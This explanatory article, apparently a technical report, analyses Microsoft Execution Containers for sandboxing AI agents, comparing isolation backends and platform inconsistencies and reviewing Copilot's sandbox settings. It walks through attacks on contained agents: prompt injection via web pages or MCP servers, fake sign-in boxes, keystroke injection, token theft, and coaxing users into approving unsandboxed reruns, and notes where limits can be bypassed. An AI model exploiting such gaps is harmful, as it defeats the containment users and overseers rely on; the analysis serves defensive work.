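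Because Windows computes the SID from the container's name, every run under the same name gets the same SID. An administrator could give that SID access to a folder of shared tools once, and all later runs could read them. But any permissions left over from one run also apply to the next.

Suppose the developer always uses the name `website-agent`, on a PC where MXC relies on permission entries. On Monday, the policy lets the agent read the server settings, and the PC loses power mid-run. The entry for the container's SID stays on the settings folder. On Tuesday, the developer gives the agent a smaller job and omits the settings from the policy. Windows computes the same SID, so Monday's entry still lets the agent read the folder, and the developer can't detect this by checking Tuesday's policy.

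MXC should prevent this by removing Monday's entry when it starts on Tuesday. The problem occurs only if that second cleanup also fails, which might happen if the power cut damaged the record of the entry or if the folder is on an external drive that isn't plugged in yet. This should be rare on any one PC, but agents start containers far more often than people install programs, and a company may have thousands of PCs. *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* raises the same concern, based on the code rather than on a demonstration. It adds that BFS registrations, proxy settings and the AppContainer profile are also stored outside the container, so they also need cleaning up.

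Two simultaneous runs can interfere with each other even if neither crashes. Microsoft warns in its reference that two sandboxes with the same identity share a profile and the file and network permissions that come from it. If a harness names every container `agent`, and one agent is working on the website while another does the accounts, each can open the other's folders. With BFS, MXC also clears registrations by name during cleanup, so the first agent to finish could cut off the second agent's access while it is still working.

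Using a new name for every run fixes both problems. Microsoft requires the identity to be unique to the sandbox, and one of its examples, `MyAgent_Sandbox_001`, ends in a number. Monday's leftover entry stays on the settings folder, but it refers to a SID that no later container has, so it gives nobody access. The drawback is that dead entries and old profiles build up on a PC that crashes often. Windows also rejects a name that matches an installed app's package, because the container would otherwise get permissions meant for that app. It skips this check only on test machines with three particular security settings changed.

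A new name does not change the files. If Monday's agent had write access to the repository, it could have changed the script that builds the site, and Tuesday's agent will run that script with whatever access Tuesday's policy allows. If the developer builds the site by hand, outside any container, the script runs with the developer's full rights. Giving each run a fresh copy of the project protects Tuesday's agent, provided nobody merges Monday's changes back without reading them. Before building by hand, the developer has to review the changes.

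## How session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account

With session isolation, MXC runs the agent under a separate Windows account and in a separate session. A session contains the programs, windows and clipboard of one sign-in, and Windows can keep several sessions open at once. When one family member picks "Switch user" to let another sign in, the first person's programs keep running out of sight, and neither person can see or click the other's windows. The agent is like the second family member, except that it works while the user is still at the keyboard.

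Microsoft suggests session isolation for jobs with many long-running programs, and for agents that need a desktop to operate ordinary applications. Without a separate session, an agent that fills in forms by moving the mouse would compete with the user for the pointer. Windows already had a preview feature of this kind, called the agent workspace. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes it as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations.

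### What changes with a separate account

| | Process isolation | Session isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The user's, with a container SID added | The agent's own |
| Desktop | The user's, if the policy allows windows | The agent's own |
| Clipboard | The user's, if the policy allows it | The agent's own |
| Saved settings | Partly the user's | The agent's own |
| User's files | Folders in the policy | Folders shared with the agent's account |

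Windows keeps a profile for each account, containing the account's documents, its part of the registry (the database where Windows and other programs save settings) and secrets that Windows encrypts with a key tied to the account. Holmwood points out that the agent can't reach any of these in the user's profile by default, because it has a different SID. In June, access keys that developers save in their Windows settings turned up inside process containers. Session isolation should also fix this leak, because Windows loads the settings from the agent's account instead of the user's.

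In a process container, the agent runs with a restricted version of the user's own access. In a separate session, Windows checks only the permissions of the agent's account. That account can't open the user's tax returns, but it may be able to open anything on the PC that is available to every account.

This could matter for the website example, where the server settings are in `C:\deploy\server-config`. By default, any signed-in account can change the contents of a new folder at the top level of drive C. If the agent's account is ordinary, the agent could edit the settings even though the policy lists them as read-only. Holmwood could not tell from the June code whether the account is ordinary or more restricted, because a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released determines this. A developer can find out by trying to write to the folder from the agent's session. If the write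 succeeds, the developer should move the settings to the user's profile or give them stricter permissions.

A separate account doesn't limit the network either. Microsoft says that an MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol) running in an agent session can't directly reach the user's files, credentials or open windows, but can use the internet. In the June version of MXC, the options for starting a program in an agent session covered its input and output, working folder, time limit and environment variables, but not network rules. A developer who needs a list of permitted hosts should therefore test whether this backend enforces it.

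### Faked windows and injected keystrokes

Suppose an agent follows instructions on a hostile web page to steal the user's password. If the agent runs in the user's session and may open windows, it can show a fake Windows sign-in box on the user's screen and wait for someone to type in it, an attack called UI spoofing. A process container can prevent this by blocking all windows, but then the agent can't operate programs that need them. With session isolation, the agent can still show the fake box, but it appears on the agent's own desktop, where the user isn't looking.

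A separate session also protects against an agent injecting keystrokes, such as typing a command into the user's terminal. Process isolation relies on the desktop limits and the low integrity level to block these keystrokes. With session isolation, they can't reach the user's terminal because Windows delivers them within the agent's session and the terminal is in another one.

The clipboard is probably the best everyday argument for a separate session. An agent in a process container would have to use the user's clipboard to copy a table from one program to another. In its own session, the agent can copy and paste without seeing anything the user has copied.

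Session isolation doesn't stop an agent from asking the user for their password. The harness shows the agent's messages on the user's desktop, and a request there may work as well as a fake sign-in box.

### From creating the account to removing it

In the June code, a full run goes through these steps:

1. **Register the harness.** MXC registers the calling program with the Windows component that manages agent sessions. If that component is missing or switched off, the run stops with a "service unavailable" error.
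2. **Create the account.** Windows creates a new account and chooses its name. MXC uses the name only in its logs and identifies the account by a separate ID.
3. **Share folders.** MXC asks Windows to give the new account access to the folders the developer has chosen. For the website, these would be the repository and the server settings.
4. **Start the session.** Windows opens a session for the account.
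5. **Run programs.** MXC starts a command in the session and relays its input and output, so the harness receives the test results as if the tests had run in the user's session.
6. **Stop the session.**
7. **Remove the account.**

MXC leaves the registration from step 1 in place at the end, because all of a program's open sessions share it and removing it would shut down the others.

The SDK groups these operations into five phases: provision, start, exec, stop and deprovision. A developer can repeat the exec phase as often as the job requires. In June, every other backend built and dismantled a container for each command. Repeating the exec phase suits an agent that works for days, since the packages it installs are still there for later commands. But a harmful script saved in the agent's profile also stays, so it is safer to create a new account for each unrelated job.

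A new account also has a new SID, so one run doesn't inherit permissions from an earlier run with the same container name. But if the harness crashes after step 5 and nothing removes the account, the PC has an extra account that can still open the shared folders. A harness that uses session isolation should therefore look for abandoned accounts when it starts.

### The danger of sharing a top-level folder

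When MXC shares a folder, Windows adds an entry for the agent's account to the folder's permission list, and everything inside the folder inherits it. This is convenient for a project with thousands of files but dangerous for `C:\Users`, which contains the profiles of everyone who uses the PC. A developer who shares `C:\Users` to save time gives the agent access to tax returns, private keys and browser data, which defeats most of the purpose of the separate account. Sharing all of drive C is even worse because it also exposes Windows and the installed programs.

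Microsoft's programmers added a stopgap to the preview. Before MXC passes a list of folders to Windows, a filter removes from it the top level of every drive and the main system folders, including the one that contains the user profiles. In a code comment, the programmers call this an "emergency mitigation" and say that the proper fix belongs in Windows itself.

The filter compares the text of each requested path with a fixed list. It is meant to catch careless requests, and its developers knew it would miss some cases. The harness chooses which folders to share, so an agent inside the session can exploit a gap only if the harness lets it make that choice. A harness that accepts folder names from the model gives the model control over part of the policy.

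The filter also drops forbidden folders without reporting an error. The run continues, but the agent can't open the files, and the developer may not know why. The same policy line can have different effects on different backends. In a process container that uses BFS, putting `C:\` on the read-write list grants access to only the top folder. With session isolation in June, the filter discarded that entry, and without the filter Windows would have shared the whole drive.

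It isn't clear whether Microsoft has since replaced the filter. According to the comment, programmers should delete `protected_paths_filter.rs` once Windows has the proper fix, so a developer can check whether the file is still in their version. Its absence would suggest that Windows has the fix, but wouldn't prove that the fix works. Sharing only the project folder is the safe choice in any version.

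### What each kind of identity can prove

An agent's identity is the label that Windows or an online service uses to tell the agent's actions from a person's. Identity is separate from containment, so a clearly labelled agent can still have far too much access. Limiting that access doesn't necessarily stop the agent from leaving records that look exactly like the user's.

Microsoft describes three kinds of identity: a local account, an Entra account, and a tag on programs that run in the user's session. Suppose a folder of customer records disappeared while an employee and an agent were both using the PC.

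If the company had turned on auditing for a folder that was later deleted, the Windows security log shows which account deleted it. An entry for the agent's local account proves that a program running under that account deleted the folder, but not that the agent chose to. The employee may have asked for the deletion, or the agent may have followed instructions in a hostile email. An investigator would need the harness's record of the conversation to tell which. The employee could also have framed the agent, since anyone who controls the harness can use it to run a command in the agent's session.

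After MXC removes a temporary account, Windows can no longer match its SID to a name, so a file the agent created may show only a long number as its owner. Companies that want to trace old actions should record which account belonged to which agent and task.

**An Entra identity** lets the agent sign in as itself to services that accept Entra. A local account is recognized only on its own PC. If the records were in the company's cloud storage and the agent used the employee's sign-in, the storage service would log the agent's activity as the employee's. With its own Entra identity, the agent can appear under the same identity in the logs of the PC and the service. In the June code, MXC passed a short-lived sign-in token to Windows for this purpose. It didn't store the token, and it kept the token's contents out of its debugging output.

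An Entra identity can also help before anything goes wrong, because a company can block the agent without blocking the employee if a service can distinguish between them. *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives this as a reason for separate identities, since people can then keep working when an agent's access needs to be restricted. The distinction fails on any service where the agent signs in with the employee's password or access key.

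For coding agents that work in the employee's own session, Microsoft says that Windows can tag the agent's processes and their tokens, which are the records of each process's account and rights. The account is still the employee's, so an investigator would have to find the tag in the log to attribute an action to the agent. A folder deletion without a tag would be weak evidence against the employee, because the agent might have asked a program that was already open, and therefore untagged, to delete the folder.

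A separate account gives stronger evidence than a tag because Windows can't run a process without an account, but it can run one without a tag. Neither identifies the agent as the source of actions that it sets up for someone else to carry out. If the agent edits the website's build script so that it deletes the records, and the employee runs the script the next morning, the log will correctly show that the employee's account deleted them.

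### An agent that needs the user's browser

An agent might have to collect last month's invoices from ten suppliers' websites where the user is already signed in. After each sign-in, the site stored a cookie in the user's browser. This small piece of data lets the browser back in without a password.

An agent in a separate session opens its own browser, which has no cookies, so it gets ten sign-in pages and can't do the job. This is how session isolation is meant to work. Even if the user shares their browser's profile folder, the agent's account can't use the cookies in it, because Chrome and Edge encrypt them with the help of a key tied to the user's account. If sharing the folder did work, it would also give the agent the cookies for the user's bank and email.

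The user has a few better choices:

- **Give the agent its own sign-ins.** If a supplier lets a customer add a second user who can only view invoices, the agent can have that account. It gets less access than the user, and the supplier's records show who downloaded what. This is the best solution when it is available, but many sites allow only one account per customer.
- **Let the agent use the user's passwords.** The agent could then do anything that the user can do on those ten sites, including placing orders. Some sites would also send a code to the user's phone. Without a visible desktop in the agent's session, the user couldn't type the password there and would have to pass it through the harness.
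- **Keep the browser work in the user's session.** A small helper program could download invoices from the ten sites and save them in a folder that the agent can read. The agent never gets the cookies, but someone has to write the helper so that it can't do anything else. If it accepts any web address from the agent, it becomes a way into every site where the user is signed in.
- **Download the invoices by hand.** This takes the user perhaps fifteen minutes a month. The agent can still do the slower work of reading the invoices and entering the amounts in a spreadsheet.

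Session isolation suits work that needs files and programs much better than work that requires acting as the user. Running the whole agent in the user's session would be easiest for the second kind of work, but it would also give the agent access to the user's bank and email accounts. For a monthly job involving ten known sites, a narrow helper or fifteen minutes of clicking by hand seems better.

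### What had shipped by December 2026

Session isolation was less mature than process isolation throughout the preview. According to Microsoft's June introduction, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, it required a Windows Insider test build, 26300.8553 or later, and developers had to turn on MXC's experimental mode. In a later revision of that document, Microsoft had moved the macOS backend from experimental to stable, but session isolation was still experimental.

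The status of session isolation after the October release is less clear. CodeReport Global lists Windows sessions among the backends for version 1.0, but the sentence ends by calling micro-VMs experimental, and that label could also cover sessions. Millward reports that the Intune policies Microsoft promised in October are for process containers. It is safer for developers to treat session isolation as experimental until Microsoft's documentation for their version of Windows clearly says otherwise.

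The first release supported only non-interactive sessions, which have no desktop that a person can see or use. Microsoft planned more capabilities for later releases, but there is no clear evidence that it had added a visible desktop by December 2026. The agent can run scripts, tests and other background programs without one, but a visible desktop was half of Microsoft's case for session isolation. Microsoft had built the Entra sign-in path into the June code, but in October it was still promising that Entra would "soon" help to distinguish an agent's activity from a user's.

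## Virtual machines, Linux containers and other operating systems

Process isolation and session isolation both run the agent's code on the same Windows kernel as the user's programs. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that runs on the real PC (the host) but has its own operating system (the guest), so the agent's code runs on a separate kernel. A program called the hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest and host apart.

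Suppose an agent installs a software package that a criminal has altered to exploit an unpatched flaw in the Windows kernel. If the agent is running in a process container, the criminal gains control of the whole PC. If it is running in a VM, the package can attack only the guest's kernel, and a successful attack gives the criminal control of a simulated computer with one project on it. To reach the host, the package needs another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the host software that passes files and network traffic to the guest. A hypervisor does far fewer jobs than a full kernel, so an attacker has fewer places to look for a flaw.

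Microsoft also justifies stronger isolation by citing research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes. But a VM doesn't fix a bad policy. If the policy lets an agent read a password and contact any server, the agent can still leak the password.

MXC's default backend on Windows shares the host's kernel, so Cloud Native Now's description of all of MXC as hypervisor-backed, with start-up times of a few milliseconds, is wrong for that backend. To use a hypervisor, a developer has to name a backend that uses one in the request's `containment` field. According to Holmwood, the developer also has to turn on the VM features in Windows and download any Linux images beforehand, because MXC does neither.

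### Windows Sandbox

Windows Sandbox is a Windows feature that opens a temporary second copy of Windows in a VM, usually so that someone can try a program they don't trust. It is MXC's heaviest backend on Windows because it runs a complete operating system.

Files enter the VM through mapped folders, which are host folders that also appear inside it. In the June code that Holmwood examined, MXC mapped a helper program and the host's copy of Python as read-only, plus one writable folder for a start-up script and logs. The helper runs commands in the VM and exchanges input and output with the host over four unencrypted network connections. Microsoft's programmers had left a note to check whether the lack of encryption matters.

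Those connections need a network, so the VM starts with networking on. The helper then sets the guest's firewall to block everything except the host, so in June an agent in this VM couldn't download packages, even from hosts the policy allowed. The firewall rules are inside the guest, where code with administrator rights could remove them.

Windows Sandbox normally deletes everything when it closes, but MXC kept one VM open and reused it for later commands, so a script could leave changed files for the next one. MXC shut the VM down by stopping every program on the PC with the same name, which would presumably also close a sandbox the user had opened for something else. Microsoft classed this backend as experimental in June.

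### The micro-VMs NanVix and Hyperlight

A micro-VM keeps the hypervisor but replaces the full operating system with a very small one. Micro-VMs start faster than ordinary VMs, and more of them fit on one PC. MXC has two micro-VM backends, and both were still experimental after version 1.0, according to the October notes, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*.

**NanVix** takes about 100 milliseconds from launch to the first line of contained code and uses about 100 MB of memory, according to MXC's documentation. At that speed, an agent that runs 200 commands, each in a new VM, would wait a total of about 20 seconds for VMs to start. Ten VMs running at once would need about 1 GB. The quick start depends on a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the memory of a VM that has already started. Snapshots are available only on Windows, so NanVix starts from scratch every time on Linux.

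MXC copies the permitted files to a temporary folder and gives the VM that copy, so the guest never opens the user's folders directly. After the run, MXC copies the writable files back. Large projects will take longer to copy, and if the user edits a file during the run, MXC may overwrite the user's version when it copies the files back.

MXC copies the files back when the program finishes by itself, even if it reports an error, but not after a crash or a timeout. Discarding the changes after a crash protects a project from a script that fails halfway through rewriting it. But under the half-hour limit in the website policy, an agent that needed 31 minutes would lose all its edits.

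With **Hyperlight**, MXC instead creates the VM within its own process and passes code to it through a function call. The guest is a unikernel, which combines one program with the few parts of an operating system that it needs. In June the program was Python, and by October developers could also choose Node.js and others. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Run Linux applications in hypervisor-isolated micro-VMs with Hyperlight* (2026) covers Hyperlight's use in cloud systems, where it can contain Python that an agent has just written or a plugin that a customer has uploaded.

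Before each run, Hyperlight restores the guest's memory from a snapshot, so nothing one script left in memory affects the next. Changes to files in a writable folder persist, because the guest works directly on the permitted folders. Each folder appears in the guest under the last part of its path, so MXC rejects a request that lists both `C:\work\config` and `C:\deploy\config`.

Neither micro-VM contains Windows, so an agent can't use either to test a Windows application. Hyperlight suits a short script that analyzes a spreadsheet, but it is probably a poor choice for a website build that starts a dozen separate tools, because a unikernel usually runs only one program.

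### Linux containers through WSL

Many AI tools are made for Linux first. Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs them on a Windows PC, using a real Linux kernel in a VM that Windows manages. MXC's `wslc` backend starts a Linux container inside that VM. The container holds a program and the files it needs, and separates the program from others that use the same Linux kernel. Code that breaks out of the container still has to get past the hypervisor to reach Windows, but it may be able to reach other containers in the same VM.

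The permitted folders appear at Linux paths, so `C:\work\website` becomes `/mnt/c/work/website`. These folders contain the user's real files, so any changes remain after the run. The container lasts for one run, but the image, the stored package it starts from, stays on the PC.

If the policy blocks the network without exceptions, the container gets no network connection. If the policy lists permitted hosts, MXC starts the container with extra privileges and sets up firewall rules inside it with iptables, a Linux tool that the image must include. This is weaker than a complete block because code in the container with the same privileges could change the rules.

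Rudra (2026) reports in *Microsoft Has Made WSL Containers Available to Everyone* that Microsoft made WSL containers generally available at the end of September. People can now start these containers themselves with the command `wslc`. The release doesn't make MXC's backend for them a finished feature, and Microsoft still classed that backend as experimental in June. Rudra also describes a new networking method, in which a Windows process running under the user's account forwards the container's traffic. VPNs and firewalls can then treat it like traffic from any other Windows program, but a firewall log may show the agent's connections as the user's.

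### Windows 365 for Agents

Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud that a company manages through Intune. If an attacker takes over the Cloud PC, the user's own PC is unaffected. The service was already generally available in June, when Microsoft listed MXC support for it as a future addition.

An agent checks out a Cloud PC for one task and then returns it, and the company pays for the time used. Microsoft calls this ephemeral but also says the PC goes back for reuse. A company should therefore find out what gets erased between tasks, especially if the payroll and marketing agents share a pool. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced persistent Cloud PCs for long-running work, but only as a private preview.

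The agent has no direct access to the user's disk, so someone has to put the files somewhere it can reach, such as the company's cloud storage. In November Microsoft also introduced a preview that lets these agents sign in with their own identities to use applications on the company's own network.

The service is meant for business applications that have no interface for other programs, so an agent has to look at the screen and click. Microsoft's operations staff use it to process large numbers of sales transactions. A separate machine offers little protection if the agent makes a mistake in the sales system itself.

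### Choosing an option

| Option | What separates the agent from the user's PC | Cost | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Access checks by the shared Windows kernel | Lowest | Coding, with many short commands |
| Session isolation | A separate account, but the same kernel | An extra account and session | Long jobs with many programs |
| Windows Sandbox | A hypervisor and a full guest Windows | A second copy of Windows | Trying unfamiliar Windows programs |
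| NanVix | A hypervisor and a tiny guest system | About 100 ms and 100 MB, plus copying | Risky scripts that need few files |
| Hyperlight | A hypervisor and a unikernel | A snapshot to restore before each run | Short Python or Node.js scripts |
| WSL containers | A container and a hypervisor | A Linux VM and an image | Tools made for Linux |
| Windows 365 for Agents | A different machine | Usage fees | Business applications with no programming interface |

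For the website job, process isolation is reasonable as long as the agent works on the company's own code. If it has to test code from a stranger, the developer could run only that step in a VM. Microsoft likewise recommends micro-VMs for untrusted outside code and sensitive data.

Anthropic also uses different sandboxes for different products. Willison (2026) noted in May that Claude Code uses the operating system's own sandbox on macOS and Linux, while Claude Cowork runs in a full VM. A company that wants a VM for regular work can use Windows Sandbox or WSL containers directly instead of waiting for MXC's backends to mature, but it must then set the limits without an MXC policy.

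### One network rule on three operating systems

MXC also runs on Linux and macOS. *Microsoft Execution Containers* says MXC separates what a workload needs from the containment details of each platform, so a developer should be able to write a policy once. The website policy is a good test of this. Its network rule, reduced to a single host, allows connections only to github.com.

| System and default backend | Effect in June 2026 | Effect in October 2026 |
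|---|---|---|
| Windows, process container | MXC refused to run | Probably as written |
| Linux, Bubblewrap | Some programs could ignore the rule | Only traffic through a proxy gets out |
| macOS, Seatbelt | The agent could contact any host | MXC refuses to run |

On Linux, the default backend is Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own restricted view of the system. Bubblewrap can cut off the network completely but can't filter it by host. So in June, MXC left the network open and used environment variables to direct programs to a proxy, which checked the host. Most download tools follow such settings, but a program that opened its own connections could reach any server. By October, MXC had blocked connections that bypass the proxy. This is safer, but a program that can't use a proxy may work on Windows and fail on Linux.

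MXC can also use LXC, which runs a more complete Linux system in each container. In June, MXC filtered the container's traffic with firewall rules tied to its virtual network connection. If MXC couldn't find that connection, it left the rules off because they might have affected the whole computer. This protected the rest of the computer, and Holmwood calls it failing closed, but the agent's own traffic would go out unfiltered unless something else stopped the run.

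MXC's behavior on macOS in June was the most dangerous. Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, can't filter by host name, so MXC treated a list of allowed hosts as permission to contact every host, even if the developer had allowed only github.com. By October, MXC rejected such lists, which is much better because the developer learns about the problem before the agent starts.

MXC's documentation tells Mac developers to put their list of hosts on a proxy instead. This works on Linux too, but on Windows the proxy was reliable only for programs that use one particular Windows component. A developer who supports all three systems therefore has to write at least two versions of the rule.

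### File rules can change too

Every backend can make a folder read-only or writable, so file rules work more consistently across backends than network rules do. But the June code handled two requests from the website example differently on each system.

The policy doesn't mention the private key in the `.ssh` folder. Windows and macOS block access to it by default. On Linux, the Bubblewrap command that Holmwood quotes first makes the entire disk readable, then adds the writable folders and hides the denied ones. An agent there could apparently read the key unless the developer had put it on the denied list.

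The systems also differ when the read-only server settings are in a subfolder of the writable repository. Bubblewrap applies the read-only rule after the writable one, so the agent can't change the settings. On macOS, permission to write to the repository also covers the subfolder, and the read-only rule adds read permission without removing write permission. The agent can therefore change the settings, as it can on Windows PCs where MXC relies on permission lists.

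The order of the rules can also block legitimate work. If a developer makes the home folder read-only and one project inside it writable, Bubblewrap applies the read-only rule last, so the agent can't edit the project. Moving the project outside the home folder would fix this.

### Willison's criticism and the case for a common layer

Simon Willison criticized the macOS network limits on Hacker News in October. According to the October notes, he pointed out that Anthropic's sandbox tool is built on the same parts of macOS but supports lists of permitted domains. A Mac developer can therefore have such a list, although Seatbelt can't provide it alone. Willison called the problem the universal challenge of putting one layer over different technologies.

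The weakness on macOS is older than MXC. In a 2025 comment, Willison, posting as simonw, complained that Apple had deprecated its sandbox tool in 2016, meaning developers should stop relying on it, but that everyone still used it. He wanted an easy, documented and supported way to limit a program's files, memory and network connections. MXC's Mac version is a documented layer over the deprecated tool, so it depends on Apple keeping that tool working.

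Another commenter, dannyw, saw MXC's value as a front end for the sandboxes each system already has. Setting them up consistently is hard, and dannyw thought it a bad idea for developers to build their own. The overlapping folders support this view, since a programmer could easily put two Bubblewrap rules in the wrong order without noticing. Someone else asked why companies keep releasing their own sandboxes instead of agreeing on a common policy format. One answer was that MXC has to work on several operating systems, a requirement that NVIDIA's OpenShell doesn't meet.

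Dannyw is right that MXC saves developers from building three sandboxes, but Willison's objection means developers still have to test all three. They could start by running the five requests from the website example on each system. In June, the upload to files.example.net would have succeeded on a Mac.

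## Which parts of an agent run inside a container

An agent on a PC usually consists of several programs, and a developer can run some of them in a container and the rest outside it. *Microsoft Execution Containers* lists the options as model-generated output, plugins, tools, the harness or the entire agent. Anything outside the container keeps the user's full rights.

### Four choices of what to contain

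The lightest option is to contain only the code the model writes. The harness stays in the user's session and starts each script in a container. But most harnesses also have built-in tools for reading and editing files, and these run as part of the harness, outside the container. If a script can't open the user's tax returns, the model can call one of those tools to open them instead. Cutting off the script's network access doesn't keep a file's contents on the PC either, because the harness sends the script's output to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers.

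A developer can also contain a single tool or plugin. Suppose a company uses a stranger's MCP server to extract figures from PDF invoices. If the server runs in a container that can read only the invoice folder, it can't steal other files, even if its author designed it to. The generated scripts and the harness still run outside the container. The server's output goes back to the model, so a hostile server can return a prompt injection along with the figures, and the harness may act on it with the user's full rights.

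When the harness runs inside a container, the policy covers its built-in tools and any program it starts. Programs that were already running, such as the user's browser, stay outside the container. If the policy lets the harness control that browser, the agent can use every site where the user is signed in.

Running the harness inside the container also has drawbacks. The harness needs internet access and usually an access key to reach its model, so both end up in the same container as the generated scripts. A developer might want a second, more restrictive container for the scripts, but a program inside an AppContainer can't create one with BaseContainer. The harness also can't hold the policy itself, so a program outside the container has to start it.

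When the whole agent runs in a container, its plugins, browser and saved memory are inside too. Only the program that sets the policy and passes on the user's requests stays outside, along with the model if it runs elsewhere. Docker's *Copilot* shows how to start GitHub's agent this way, with one command that names a project folder. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a set of notes from August, describes Docker's sandbox as a micro-VM.

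GitHub also offers a cloud sandbox, which runs the agent's commands on a Linux machine in a data center. At GitHub's published preview prices, an hour with 4 GB of memory costs about 13 cents. The agent can't reach the user's other files there, but it can still ruin the project or use its GitHub sign-in to change code online.

### What GitHub Copilot contains

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, uses MXC for local sandboxing in Copilot. On 7 October, it made this feature generally available in the command-line version of Copilot (Copilot CLI), the Copilot app, and sessions in the code editor Visual Studio Code that use the Agent Host component (GitHub, 2026). The June preview sandboxed only the shell commands that Copilot ran (GitHub, 2026). The finished version can also sandbox MCP servers on the PC and language servers, programs that check code for errors while someone edits it.

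Copilot itself runs outside the container. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that the built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and have a separate permission system. According to the August notes, the file tools in Copilot CLI also run outside the sandbox and follow the policy only on a best-effort basis. Windows can't enforce the policy on them because they run inside the CLI with the user's ordinary rights.

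The sandbox is off unless the user turns it on or an employer requires it. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* gives slightly different defaults for the two products:

| Setting | Copilot CLI | Copilot app |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user enables it | Off |
| Internet access in the sandbox | Allowed | Allowed |
| Local network access | Blocked | Allowed |
| Git and GitHub commands that need a sign-in | Allowed | Allowed |

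Suppose the developer from the website example enables the sandbox in Copilot CLI, starts it in the website's repository and keeps the other defaults. A script can edit the repository. It can't read or change the server settings, which are in a folder outside the repository, so the developer has to add that folder as read-only to let the script read them. The script can't access the private key either, since GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* says the defaults don't open the whole home folder. (According to the notes, the home folder was still readable in August, which would apparently have exposed the key.) But the upload to files.example.net succeeds, because Copilot's sandbox allows internet access unless the user blocks it.

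The open network is riskier because GitHub also gives sandboxed commands default read access to the settings and caches of developer tools, including the access tokens that package managers store there. A script could read the token a developer uses to publish npm packages and send it to a stranger, who could release an altered package under the developer's name. The developer can prevent this by turning off developer-tool access and granting access to the necessary folders one by one.

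GitHub protects its own credentials better. Scripts receive a placeholder, and a proxy on the PC inserts the real credential only into requests to approved addresses, much as Varlock's proxy does. In Copilot CLI on Windows, this works only if the user allows local network access, which lets scripts contact other machines on a home or office network.

A list of permitted hosts also relies on a proxy. GitHub warns that programs on Windows can ignore the proxy and connect directly, which they can't do on macOS or Linux. This casts doubt on the earlier, indirect evidence that MXC 1.0 enforces host rules on Windows, since GitHub would presumably use that feature if it were ready. Until a test on the PC shows otherwise, a developer should assume that programs can bypass a host list on Windows, and should block the network completely for sensitive work.

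Copilot also needs a newer version of Windows than MXC does, either Windows 11 25H2 or 26H1, with particular updates and support for BaseContainer. If Windows can't enforce the requested policy, the command fails instead of running without a sandbox. These requirements should keep Copilot from using MXC's oldest method, which can leave stray permission entries on the user's folders.

In Visual Studio Code's description, the sandbox is an extra layer around certain programs, not a virtual machine, a boundary between user accounts, or a replacement for security software on the PC. That is a fair description of process isolation, and more modest than the one in GitHub's launch post, which calls it a "secure execution boundary".

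### What the user can override

When the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot can ask the user for permission to rerun it with broader access. This option is on by default in the CLI. The user can approve that one command, leave it blocked or, if the policy permits, turn off the sandbox for the rest of the session. A command that runs outside the sandbox has the user's ordinary access and may receive real credentials instead of placeholders.

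On some Windows PCs, Copilot first retries the command with looser file limits but the same network limits. If the command still fails, the same approval allows Copilot to run it without a sandbox. A user who doesn't read the whole prompt may therefore think they are only granting access to one more folder.

An attacker could exploit this with a prompt injection that makes the agent run a command the sandbox will block, then give the user a plausible reason to approve it. Approval prompts should at least be rarer than with an agent that asks before every command.

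An employer can prevent employees from bypassing the sandbox by setting `sandbox.allowBypass` to false. If the employer requires the sandbox but still permits bypasses, an employee can type `/sandbox disable` and work without it until the session ends.

Copilot CLI doesn't accept sandbox settings from files in the repository, so an agent can't loosen its next policy by editing a project file.

### OpenClaw, OpenShell, Codex, Hermes and Manus

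Microsoft's June announcement included several partners, some with working software and others with only plans. By October, Millward was reporting a longer list of agents that support MXC.

| Product | Microsoft's June announcement | Millward's October list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Running on Windows with MXC | Supported |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Coming to Windows, built on MXC | Supported |
| OpenAI Codex | OpenAI exploring its use | Supported |
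| Hermes Agent | Planned for a new Windows app | Expected later |
| Manus | Praise, but no stated integration | Expected later |

An agent that supports MXC may run only some of its parts in a container, and the container may be off by default. Copilot, for example, supports MXC, but a user who never opens its settings may get no containment.

**OpenClaw** had the closest link to Microsoft's development work. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, the collaboration began informally when OpenClaw's creator contacted Microsoft, which then helped build a native Windows app and used it to test MXC's limits. Microsoft said in June that OpenClaw's gateway, which connects the agent to the user's chat apps, and its node, which carries out actions on the PC, both run on Windows using MXC. Microsoft's statement could mean that MXC contains the harness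 or only the commands it starts. The difference matters a lot for an agent that takes instructions from chat messages.

**OpenShell** is NVIDIA's software for running other companies' agents in sandboxes, so it suits developers who want to contain a whole agent without changing its code. On Windows, it uses MXC underneath. Nous Research, which makes **Hermes Agent**, plans to use both OpenShell and MXC. Its chief executive, Dillon Rolnick, said that developers of continuously running agents need to trust that the controls will hold.

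OpenAI was more cautious about **Codex** in June, when David Wiesen, a member of its technical staff, said that working with Microsoft "allows us to explore new patterns" for running code safely. By October, Codex was on the supported list. In a statement, Tao Zhang, the chief product officer of **Manus**, described what MXC gives developers but did not say that Manus would adopt it.

Millward also lists Unsloth AI and LM Studio, an app for running models on a PC, as supporting MXC. Perplexity, Box and several others are due to add support later.

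The strongest praise came from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on stage with Microsoft's Satya Nadella at the October event. Huang said that MXC would revolutionize how developers build and deploy agents, and added, "Without it, nonstarter." NVIDIA has a stake in MXC because OpenShell on Windows depends on it, and the same event promoted Windows PCs with NVIDIA chips. The other partners quoted in Microsoft's announcement also want their agents to work well on Windows and look safe to corporate buyers. The partners' support is good evidence that they consider MXC worth adopting, but we can't infer much from it about how well the containers isolate agents.

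### An agent that does not use MXC

MXC protects a user only if a developer builds it into an agent or an organization requires it. Otherwise, the agent keeps the user's full rights. Installing MXC for one agent doesn't contain any others. A developer could run Copilot in a well-written sandbox while an uncontained agent in another window has access to the same repository and the private key.

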